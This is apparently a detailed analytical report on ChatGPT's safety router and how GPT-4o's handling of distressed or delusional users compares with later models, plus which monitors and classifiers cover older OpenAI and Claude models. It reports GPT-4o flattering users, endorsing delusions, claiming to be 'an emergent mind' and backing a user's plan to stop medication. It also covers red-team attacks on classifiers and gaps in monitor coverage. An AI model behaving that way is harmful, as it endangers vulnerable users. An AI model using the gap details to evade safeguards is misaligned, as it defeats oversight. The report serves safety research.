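OpenAI made the same point in a footnote to its October figures. It described a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags), and said that useful recall meant accepting some false positives. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

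OpenAI hasn't published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the router, either in its posts about it or in the two system card addenda. The scores in those documents measure how well a model answers a message once it has it, not whether the message reaches it. The closest thing to a published finding is OpenAI's admission in August 2025, before the router existed, that some content had got past its blocking system, usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. The safety router may have used a different classifier, but the admission is a reason not to assume that the router caught nearly everything.

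OpenAI's prevalence estimates depend on how well it detects rare conversations, and it warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly. The estimates still give a sense of scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time.

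With numbers that large, it was reasonable for OpenAI to tolerate many false alarms. A user diverted by mistake gets one answer that doesn't sound like GPT-4o, while a missed case could leave someone in a crisis with a model that OpenAI itself considered less safe. False alarms still do some harm, especially to someone who gets several in an evening.

### What users objected to

OpenAI had the most trouble answering the complaint that the switch was silent. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that paying users couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had switched models. One of them called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Turley replied that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. But users would only ask if they already suspected a switch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto,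 Fast, and Thinking modes* had described a label, added in August, that named the model behind an answer when the user hovered over the "Regenerate" button. It isn't clear whether that label revealed safety switches.

OpenAI had some defence, since it had announced the plan more than three weeks earlier and said that routing would override the user's choice. But in May it had also promised to announce even subtle changes, and replacing the model for some messages is more than a subtle change.

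The obvious remedy would have been a visible notice on each diverted answer, and its possible drawbacks don't seem serious enough to justify giving no notice. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, complained that by citing "acute distress" OpenAI was implicitly treating every diverted user as a possible crisis case. A badly worded notice would have told those users so directly. It could also have taught people which feelings to leave out if they wanted GPT-4o to keep answering.

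Lex's analysis is also the most detailed evidence that the router diverted messages unnecessarily. It covers 48 interactions with a persona the user had named "Nexus". The request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Other diverted messages expressed mild pleasure or asked about the persona's point of view, and none of the quoted examples suggests distress.

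This evidence comes from one user, however, and supports less than Lex claims. The prompts were meant for GPT-5, not GPT-4o. Lex selected the diverted messages for study and used another language model to sort them, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often harmless messages were diverted in general. If the detector also read earlier parts of the conversation, the two requests to "distil" may have differed in more than their wording. The analysis also predates the change of 3 October. Still, The Decoder reported that other users had found similar results, and Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" would cover much of what Lex saw. The evidence is fairly convincing that in late September the router was catching affectionate and personal messages as well as desperate ones, though how often is unknown.

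Some users also complained that the switch broke the continuity of their conversations. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a Plus subscriber wrote that long chats with GPT-4o would change to a more restricted GPT-5 and stay there, whatever the subject and whichever model they picked afterwards. OpenAI's support staff had told them it was a safety routing test. A lasting switch doesn't match Turley's description of temporary, per-message switching. The subscriber suspected a bug, but the detector may instead have kept flagging the conversation because of the same earlier messages.

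Altman addressed the complaints on the October livestream, when a user asked why OpenAI's idea of safety required "lying to users" about which model they were using (*Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, 2025). He conceded that the company had "mis-rolled this one out". He said the router was meant to let people keep GPT-4o while moving them to another model in situations where GPT-4o's behaviour was really harmful, until OpenAI had better ways of checking users' ages.

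He defended the principle more firmly than the execution. He said GPT-4o had "some real problems" and that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using it. He also said OpenAI had a duty to protect minors, as well as adults who were not in a frame of mind to choose what they really wanted. A person in a manic episode may be very sure that they want the model that agrees with them, which strengthens the argument for overriding a user's choice. But this only justifies diverting people in that state, and the arithmetic above suggests that they were probably a small minority of those the router diverted.

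Altman promised that adults who had verified their age would get "quite a lot of flexibility", though not a complete opt-out, even if they signed a waiver releasing OpenAI from liability. He hoped to ship a more permissive adult mode in December. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement at the end of January 2026, it had introduced age prediction in most markets but still described the adult version as work in progress, so most people who wanted GPT-4o without the router probably never got it.

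### Risk that builds up over a conversation

Routing individual messages works best when a single message shows the danger, but often none does. Someone may mention feeling hopeless and, two hours later, ask an ordinary question about medicines. A detector that relied mainly on the latest message would send that question to GPT-4o.

A model's own training is also least dependable in long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that parts of its models' safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. This was a particular problem for GPT-4o, since the people most attached to it were presumably among those having the longest conversations.

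OpenAI worked on the problem in its newer models first. In October it said its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from the end of February, mentioned new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 14 May 2026, describes how the company trained ChatGPT to connect earlier warning signs with later requests. OpenAI also added "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for the task. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. If a person says in one chat that they want to hurt someone and asks a related but innocent-looking question in another, the summary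 gives the model a reason to be careful.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI didn't give the starting scores, so readers can't tell how often the models still failed. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some may get a person's history wrong. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the summaries and those without them.

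This approach could in principle have made a router much better by giving the detector access to what a person had said an hour or a week before. But OpenAI described it three months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT's menu, and named only GPT-5.5 Instant in the results. It probably never protected the people who had chosen GPT-4o for their longest and most personal conversations.

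## Was GPT-4o less safe for distressed users than its replacements?

In conversations involving delusions or suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o was clearly less safe than GPT-5 after OpenAI retrained it in October 2025. GPT-4o also did worse on delusions than the later OpenAI models that researchers have compared with it. It is much less certain that GPT-4o was worse than the first GPT-5, which replaced it in August. GPT-4o may even have been more cautious than that version when someone asked directly for dangerous information.

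### OpenAI's clinician study

OpenAI published its most direct evidence when it retrained GPT-5 in October. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations and judged whether each was desirable. OpenAI reported that the retrained GPT-5 gave undesired answers less often than GPT-4o did.

| Subject of the conversation | Sample size | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
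|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, and OpenAI didn't publish how often GPT-4o failed. A 52% reduction could mean a drop from 60 undesired answers per 100 suicide conversations to about 29, in which case both models would be unsafe, or from 10 to about 5, in which case both would be fairly good. The conversations were also deliberately hard, as in OpenAI's automated tests, so even absolute rates wouldn't show how often the models fail in everyday use.

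The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so any single rating is unreliable. Their disagreement can't easily explain the gap between the models, though, because random errors tend to make two models look more alike. Bias is harder to rule out, because OpenAI didn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written an answer, and the same network of clinicians had helped define a good answer.

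### What OpenAI had tested by August

When OpenAI moved people from GPT-4o to GPT-5, its main claim in this area was that GPT-5 flattered users less. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), published on 27 August, it said GPT-5 showed "substantial improvements in areas like sycophancy". But a model can flatter less and still respond badly to someone who thinks strangers are controlling their thoughts. OpenAI did not yet have a standard test for that situation or for emotional reliance. It created both tests for the October retraining and only then ran them on the August model.

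In OpenAI's tests, the 15 August version scored only 27% on mental health and 51% on emotional reliance, compared with 93% and 98% for the 3 October version. The later system card has somewhat different scores but the same pattern. The August version scored above 80% on self-harm tests, which OpenAI had been running for longer.

GPT-4o is missing from these results, although OpenAI could have run the same tests on it. Without its scores, OpenAI's figures don't show that the first GPT-5 was any better than GPT-4o for people with delusions.

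OpenAI's figures are weak evidence that the first GPT-5, the August version, handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that in difficult mental health conversations on ChatGPT, the October version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory answers than the August version. The clinicians found that it gave 39% fewer than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave 100 bad answers, the October version would give 61, and the August version 61 ÷ 0.35, or about 174. These numbers can't be taken literally, because the 65% comes from real traffic and the 39% from clinicians' judgments of selected cases. But the two improvements don't show steady progress from GPT-4o through the first GPT-5 to the second.

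### A comparison from late August

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, an independent study by Shen and colleagues, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT web app on 28 and 29 August 2025. The timing suited a comparison because paying users had GPT-4o back, and OpenAI had not yet introduced the safety router or retrained GPT-5.

The researchers wrote 79 prompts reflecting symptoms of psychosis and 79 ordinary control prompts, then gave them all to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the version of ChatGPT available without an account. Clinicians who didn't know which version had answered rated each reply as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate. In one exchange described by The Washington Times (2026), ChatGPT responded to a paranoid suspicion about a man by offering to help the user "spot the clues".

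The study's odds ratios compare the odds of an inappropriate reply to a psychotic prompt with the odds for a control prompt. The ratio was 14 for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 6 to 37) and 9 for GPT-5 (4 to 21), a difference too uncertain to show that either model was safer. The free version's ratio was 43, significantly worse than GPT-5's. In August 2025, moving a subscriber from GPT-4o to GPT-5 therefore probably made little difference to how ChatGPT answered a single psychotic message, and free users were worse off than subscribers on either model.

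The study also appeared too late to guide anyone's choice of model. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT unwittingly reinforces users’ psychotic ideations*, the researchers noted that OpenAI had released at least two new versions of ChatGPT since their tests.

### What happens over twenty turns

Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, uses a simulated user to try to reproduce conversations in which the user and the chatbot gradually talk each other into something, which single prompts can't do. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the open-source model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 grades the replies. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 came top with more than 86 points, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

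Results like these depend heavily on the invented user. Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but well in a similar test by Tim Hua. Hua wrote in *AI induced psychosis* that the model was probably susceptible to Spiral-Bench's persona but not to his. In *AI Craziness Notes*, thezvi described Hua's characters as people with mental problems that could lead to psychosis, and Spiral-Bench's as closer to a "would-be internet crackpot". GPT-4o's rank against other companies' models may therefore reflect the choice of persona more than the model itself.

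Spiral-Bench has two further weaknesses as a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5. It uses GPT-5 to grade GPT-5, and it reaches the models through the API, without ChatGPT's system prompt or router. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) addressed both. The study took 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and ran each one with both models in the ChatGPT app and through the API. Research assistants copied every message in the app by hand. Two assistants graded each reply, giving one to three points for each instance of a harmful or protective behaviour.

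| Average points per reply | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, app | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All protective behaviours | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was about three times GPT-5's in the app and more than six times GPT-5's through the API. Each column covers only 14 conversations, and the graders often disagreed about individual replies. Still, the difference in harmful behaviour is far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

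In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly at the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o had calmed the user for about five turns and then "started to escalate rapidly". In a conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o told the user "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo.

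GPT-4o was much safer in the app than through the API, possibly because of ChatGPT's system prompt or its safety router. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October 2025. If they tested the app at about the same time, newer models may have written some of the replies that the study attributes to GPT-4o. The results by subject fit the router explanation. GPT-4o's protective behaviour outweighed its harmful behaviour in three of five conversations about mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracies. A distress detector would probably miss a calm discussion of redacted vaccine contracts. The study can't establish which explanation is right, but its API results are the better guide to how GPT-4o behaves without the app's system prompt or router.

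Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with Spiral-Bench's August results for the same openings. GPT-4o had barely changed, which is consistent with OpenAI's release notes listing no retraining. GPT-5's chat model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but showed more protective than harmful behaviour in October. The researchers present this as a warning about models that change under a fixed name. The most likely cause is the retraining that OpenAI released on 3 October, since the model name the researchers used pointed to whichever version was then running in ChatGPT.

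If so, the reversal is independent evidence that the first GPT-5 chat model handled delusions badly. It also suggests that the GPT-5 at the top of Spiral-Bench's August table was the reasoning model sold to developers, not the chat model that most ChatGPT users were talking to.

### A hundred turns with one delusional user

By the time GPT-4o left ChatGPT, its successors were much further ahead on safety. In April 2026, 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reported that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had tested GPT-4o against GPT-5.2 and three models from other companies. Their fictional user, Lee, was depressed and withdrawn, and believed that reality was a computer simulation. The researchers tested each model with 0, 50 and all 116 turns of earlier conversation.

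GPT-4o accepted Lee's claims more readily as the conversation history grew. At the start it told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, but by the end it was calling itself "an emergent mind". When Lee considered stopping his medication, GPT-4o accepted that mood stabilisers were dulling his perception of the simulation and proposed keeping a log of what he perceived without them.

GPT-5.2 became more careful over the same conversation. When it was asked to write a letter telling Lee's family about the simulation, it declined to present the simulation as real and offered a letter in which Lee would say he was struggling and needed help. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.2 had "effectively reversed" GPT-4o's safety profile. They tested only one character and one central delusion, but Kirgis and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

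### Real conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real chat histories shared by eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Most of the transcripts were from GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 extracts of up to 20 messages. They gave each model an extract up to one of the user's messages, collected its reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the next test. GPT-5.1 judged the replies, using a method that had agreed with human raters a little under 80% of the time.

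The researchers accessed every model through an API. The table shows the share of replies with each behaviour for four OpenAI models, in order of release.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 18.5% | 36.7% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Misrepresents itself as sentient | 18.1% | 45.4% | 40.8% | 13.9% |
| Attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 23.6% | 45.1% | 38.6% | 6.7% |
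| Discourages self-harm | 16.6% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 70.0% |
| Discourages violence | 7.2% | 7.2% | 5.7% | 51.0% |

OpenAI's clinician study lacked absolute rates like these, though these too come from conversations chosen because they had gone badly. GPT-4o was roughly twice as likely to endorse a delusion as GPT-4 Turbo, the model before it, and GPT-4.1 was hardly better a year later. Age alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-4o's weakness with delusions, which OpenAI took more than a year to fix.

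The selection of extracts is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because they come from exchanges it had already handled badly. GPT-5.4 may have weaknesses that don't show up in these transcripts. This bias seems unlikely to account for a gap as wide as 36.7% against 1.2%, and the main differences between the two models kept the same direction whichever participant the researchers left out. The self-harm results are less secure than the delusion results because they come from only six people.

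On the other hand, the version tested may have been milder than the one people were using. Moore and colleagues tested the November 2024 snapshot, which developers could still request, whereas the GPT-4o that OpenAI restored to ChatGPT dated from about March 2025. Their tests also left out ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. GPT-4o behaved in delusional ways in 50% of its new replies, compared with 86% of the replies in the original transcripts. Much of that drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked the worst passages, but they thought the missing parts of the product might also have contributed.

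GPT-5.4 also gave some unsafe replies. With 350 earlier messages added to the history, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Some recent models from other companies did worse than GPT-4o. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each endorsed delusions in about 62% of replies, so someone who switched from GPT-4o to one of them could have been at greater risk. OpenAI and Google helped fund the study.

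### When people ask for something dangerous

The evidence favours GPT-4o, however, when a test asks for harmful information and doesn't involve a false belief. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-governmental organisation, published a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the Center sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often and was more likely to keep a risky conversation going. The 99% in the headline seems to refer to the second finding, not to the share of GPT-5's answers that contained harmful information.

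The Center blamed GPT-5's safe-completion training. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reported the Center's view that this method prevented unsafe answers less effectively than GPT-4o's refusals had. This is plausible, because a model that tries to help with part of a request has more chances to reveal something it shouldn't, and even a partial answer may harm a person with an eating disorder.

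The Center's result is compatible with the delusion studies because the Center tested for a different failing. GPT-4o could refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions and still agree, an hour into a conversation, that the user had been chosen to save the world. The Center also published its findings eleven days after OpenAI released the retrained GPT-5, so it probably tested the August version. The retraining raised GPT-5's score on requests for self-harm instructions from 81% to 89% in OpenAI's own test, which may have narrowed or closed the gap with GPT-4o.

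In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) found a similar trade-off with a different method. They gave GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same 14 scripted conversations through the API, ran each five times, and used an automated system to score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis, averaging 9.2 to 8.4, but lower on avoiding unsafe advice, averaging 9.3 to 9.7.

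Some serious lapses don't show up in the averages. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But when a user described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini only 7.6. For someone in immediate danger, missing the crisis is usually a worse mistake than giving less safe advice, so these results still favour the newer model.

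Both sets of scores need some caution because the first author's company owns the scoring system, and nobody had yet checked it against clinicians' ratings. GPT-5-mini was also a small model, not the one most GPT-4o subscribers were moved to. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested even smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, on messages from people in crisis. It found GPT-5 nano less likely to respond harmfully, with inappropriate or harmful answers in 1.7% of self-harm cases and 1.2% of cases involving suicidal thoughts.

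Later versions of GPT-5 didn't steadily improve at handling requests for harmful information. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found harmful answers to prompts about self-harm and suicide in 12% of cases for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. The study presents Ash, a therapy chatbot, as a safer alternative, with a rate of 0.4%, so its figures need confirmation from researchers without a competing product. If the figures are roughly right, users whom OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 became less safe in this respect.

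### Did the safer models lose GPT-4o's empathy?

Many people who wanted GPT-4o back said its successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this and found almost no difference in empathy. GPT-4o scored 8.7 on average, and both newer models scored 8.8. They suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments, because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's.

A simpler explanation is that people missed GPT-4o's expressions of affection. In conversations chosen for this kind of behaviour, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o expressed romantic interest in 50% of its replies and friendship in 42%, compared with 21% and 10% for GPT-5.4. A scoring system designed by a clinical psychologist may give full marks to a reply that recognises someone's feelings and suggests sensible help, but a person who has lost a chatbot that said it loved them will notice that the affection is gone. If that affection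 is what people missed, OpenAI couldn't have restored all of GPT-4o's warmth without restoring some of the behaviour that researchers count as a risk.

### From bad answers to harm

All these studies measured what the models wrote, not its effects on users. Hospital records come closer to measuring harm, though they can't isolate the effect of one model. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of a large American medical institution for patients whose psychosis had worsened through chatbot use. It found many cases after GPT-4o's release, most commonly among people in their first episode of psychosis.

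The study connects the timing with GPT-4o's known sycophancy but states that its design can't establish the cause. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model while the number of users was growing fast and doctors were starting to ask patients about chatbots. Recorded cases would probably have risen with a safer model too, though perhaps by less.

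## Which new safeguards reach older models sold through APIs and clouds?

Few of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced since 2025 clearly protect older models used through an API. OpenAI built its safety router and age prediction for ChatGPT. Its developer guide describes checks on dangerous biology and chemistry requests only for GPT-5 and later models. Anthropic runs its strongest classifiers on the models it considers capable enough to need them, which include several older Claude models but not Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025.

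The companies sometimes state that a safeguard covers an older model and sometimes rule it out, but often they don't mention the model at all. An unmentioned model may still be protected, because companies don't always disclose their safeguards in full. OpenAI, for example, left out details of its defences from *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that could help people get round them. But a business choosing a model can rely only on what the company has promised, which is often very little for older models.

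### Protections built for ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI announced the safety router as a change to ChatGPT, whereas API customers specify the model they want. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), developers got "direct access" to GPT-5's reasoning models. The safety router therefore probably doesn't affect GPT-4o, o3 or o4-mini in the API, though this is an inference from how the API works, and OpenAI hasn't said so.

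Age prediction depends even more on ChatGPT itself. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that OpenAI began introducing it on consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, a model uses behaviour and account information to estimate whether the account holder is under 18. Teenagers then get extra protection from sensitive content. An adult placed in the teenage version by mistake can prove their age through an outside firm, Persona, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

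The age prediction is tied to a person's ChatGPT account, so it should have applied whichever model they chose. It could have covered GPT-4o for at most 24 days, because OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. API requests usually come from another company's software, so OpenAI has no ChatGPT account to assess. The developer of a homework helper built on GPT-4o, for example, has to work out which users are children.

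### Which OpenAI models have a biology monitor?

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had a biology monitor from the start, a separate reasoning model that can block their answers. OpenAI added it even though it reported in the models' April 2025 system card that neither had reached "High" biological capability, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards. A model counts as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat.

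OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had produced in about a thousand hours of attacks. The monitor missed four, catching 98.7%. Real attackers would be harder to stop because they can try another approach after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for such cases. In June 2025, OpenAI said that running these defences on models below the threshold had helped it improve the defences before a more capable model arrived.

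The first release that OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for the user. GPT-5 Thinking followed in August 2025 and was the first such model in the API. Its monitor uses a fast classifier to check whether text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines whether the answer is safe to show. This system covers all traffic to GPT-5 Thinking and its mini version. Under new rules for API customers, OpenAI can also hold back an answer until the monitor has checked it, ask developers for identity or payment details, and screen the traffic of customers whose data it has agreed not to store.

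OpenAI doesn't list o3, o4-mini or GPT-4o among the models the two-stage monitor covers. It doesn't list GPT-5's fast chat model either, although that model was new and the direct successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI evidently chose models by capability rather than age.

The later guide for API developers doesn't make clear whether o3 kept its original monitor. In the November 2026 version, OpenAI still describes checks only on requests to GPT-5. The simplest explanation consistent with the documents is that o3 kept its original monitor and the newer penalties begin with GPT-5.

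Running a monitor on o3 matters a great deal because o3 is worse at refusing than its successor, GPT-5 Thinking. In August 2025 OpenAI tested the models' own safety training, without the monitor, on difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields. o3 avoided an unsafe answer 82.9% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 92.1%. At those rates, o3 would give 171 unsafe answers to 1,000 such prompts and GPT-5 Thinking would give 79. A monitor that caught 98.7% of o3's unsafe answers would let only about two through. This estimate combines results from two different tests, and a determined attacker would do better, but it suggests that an old model with a working monitor can be much safer than a new one without a monitor.

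The penalties leave another gap. OpenAI says a blocked end user loses all access to its models, but then describes the block as an error on future GPT-5 requests. If the narrower description is accurate, someone banned for seeking dangerous biological information could continue with an older model in the same product. When a biology or cybersecurity request needs extra checks, OpenAI also tells the user they can retry with a faster, less capable model, so it clearly doesn't think every model needs the same scrutiny.

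GPT-4o is the least documented of the three. OpenAI compared o3's monitor to one it used for GPT-4o's image generation, but didn't mention a monitor for GPT-4o's text. In June 2025 it claimed to have monitors on "all product surfaces with frontier models". That may have included GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, but OpenAI didn't define "frontier models".

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that additional automated safeguards apply to API models classified as High or Critical for cybersecurity, and names GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Customers whose traffic looks suspicious can temporarily lose access to those models. o3 and o4-mini did not reach High for cybersecurity, so these safeguards do not apply to them.

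### What OpenAI leaves to developers

A firm that builds a companion app on GPT-4o has to supply most of the protection itself. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers use the moderation service, test their apps, make users log in, limit how much text users can enter, and give users a way to report problems to a person. The moderation service works with GPT-4o too, and developers can request its scores together with an answer.

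Moderation filters also need upkeep. OpenAI shut down its older text-moderation models in October 2025 and told developers to switch to a successor. A small firm that had stopped developing its product would have had to update it to keep the filter working.

Developers can't give GPT-4o the training that its successors received. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for flattery and using the score as a reward signal. On the company's sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-5's chat model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. A developer can use a system prompt to tell GPT-4o not to flatter people, but OpenAI notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

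### Which Claude models have ASL-3 protections?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, ties a model's protections to its capability. The baseline, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy required ASL-3 once a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic couldn't yet show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as the first model to get these protections.

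The main ASL-3 safeguard against misuse is a set of constitutional classifiers. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations about these weapons to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. The classifiers check the user's messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for jailbreaks that got through. Some users are exempt from the blocking.

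This design makes it much easier to keep an older model safe. When somebody discovers a new jailbreak, Anthropic can generate similar attacks and retrain the classifier on them without changing Claude. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which are still on the policy's page, include regular classifier updates based on red-teaming, bug bounties and other monitoring (Anthropic, 2026).

The table groups the generally available models by the protection that Anthropic gave them at release.

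| Protection at release | Claude models |
|---|---|
| ASL-2 | All models before May 2025, including Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7; Sonnet 4 (May 2025); Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) |
| ASL-3 | Opus 4 (May 2025); Opus 4.1; Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025); Opus 4.5 (November 2025); Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Real-time classifiers under a revised policy, which no longer always uses the ASL labels | Opus 4.7 (April 2026); Opus 4.8; Sonnet 5; Fable 5; Opus 5; Fable 5.1; Opus 5.5; Sonnet 5.5; Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) |

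By autumn 2026 Anthropic had retired Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Of the models it had released from May 2025 onwards without ASL-3 protections or their successors, only Haiku 4.5 was still on sale. Its replacement, Haiku 5.5, has the classifiers, so customers who switch gain them automatically.

Claude Opus 3 is a special case because Anthropic has kept it available to some users since retiring it in January 2026. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it stated that it had deployed all its previous models under ASL-2, and Opus 3 was one of them. ASL-2 does not require constitutional classifiers, but Anthropic could have added them later because its policy allows stronger protections than the required ones.

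### What ASL-3 does not cover

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections narrowly, to block long, detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and especially universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole series of dangerous answers. They aren't meant to stop a model from giving a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, and they don't protect users who are suicidal or losing touch with reality.

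Protection in those conversations depends on the model's training and the system prompt, and varies even among models with the same weapons classifiers. Anthropic tests how often its models respond appropriately throughout long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in its own app. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 82% of conversations, Opus 4.8 in 85%, Opus 5 in 90% and Fable 5 in 96%. A customer could not infer this difference from knowing only that Sonnet 4.6 has ASL-3 protections.

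Anthropic can fix some weaknesses through the system prompt, but only in its own app. For example, the prompt directs Claude to refer people with eating disorders to a helpline run by the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of one that the National Eating Disorders Association has closed. A model could easily have learned the closed helpline's number in training. API customers have to add the correction themselves, and they may not know that the helpline has closed. Anthropic encourages them to adopt safeguards comparable to its own wherever users may be in distress.

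### Could newer cyber safeguards protect older Claude models?

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are the clearest evidence that a company can build a new safeguard around an existing model and still sell the model without it. In June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published the results of attacks by an automated agent, a version of Opus 4.7 without its safety training. The agent had up to 400 turns per attempt to make each model complete realistic hacking tasks, and it could rewind or restart the conversation when the model or its safeguards blocked it.

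The agent completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as having no "blocking cyber safeguards". It also completed most of them with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which had safeguards. It completed 5% of them with Fable 5, which had stricter classifiers.

Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack the stricter safeguards, mostly on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar ones. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs found one method that could exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt it to the final version of the safeguards. Fable's defences evidently also worked on the previous model, although Opus 4.8 customers had the weaker ones at the time.

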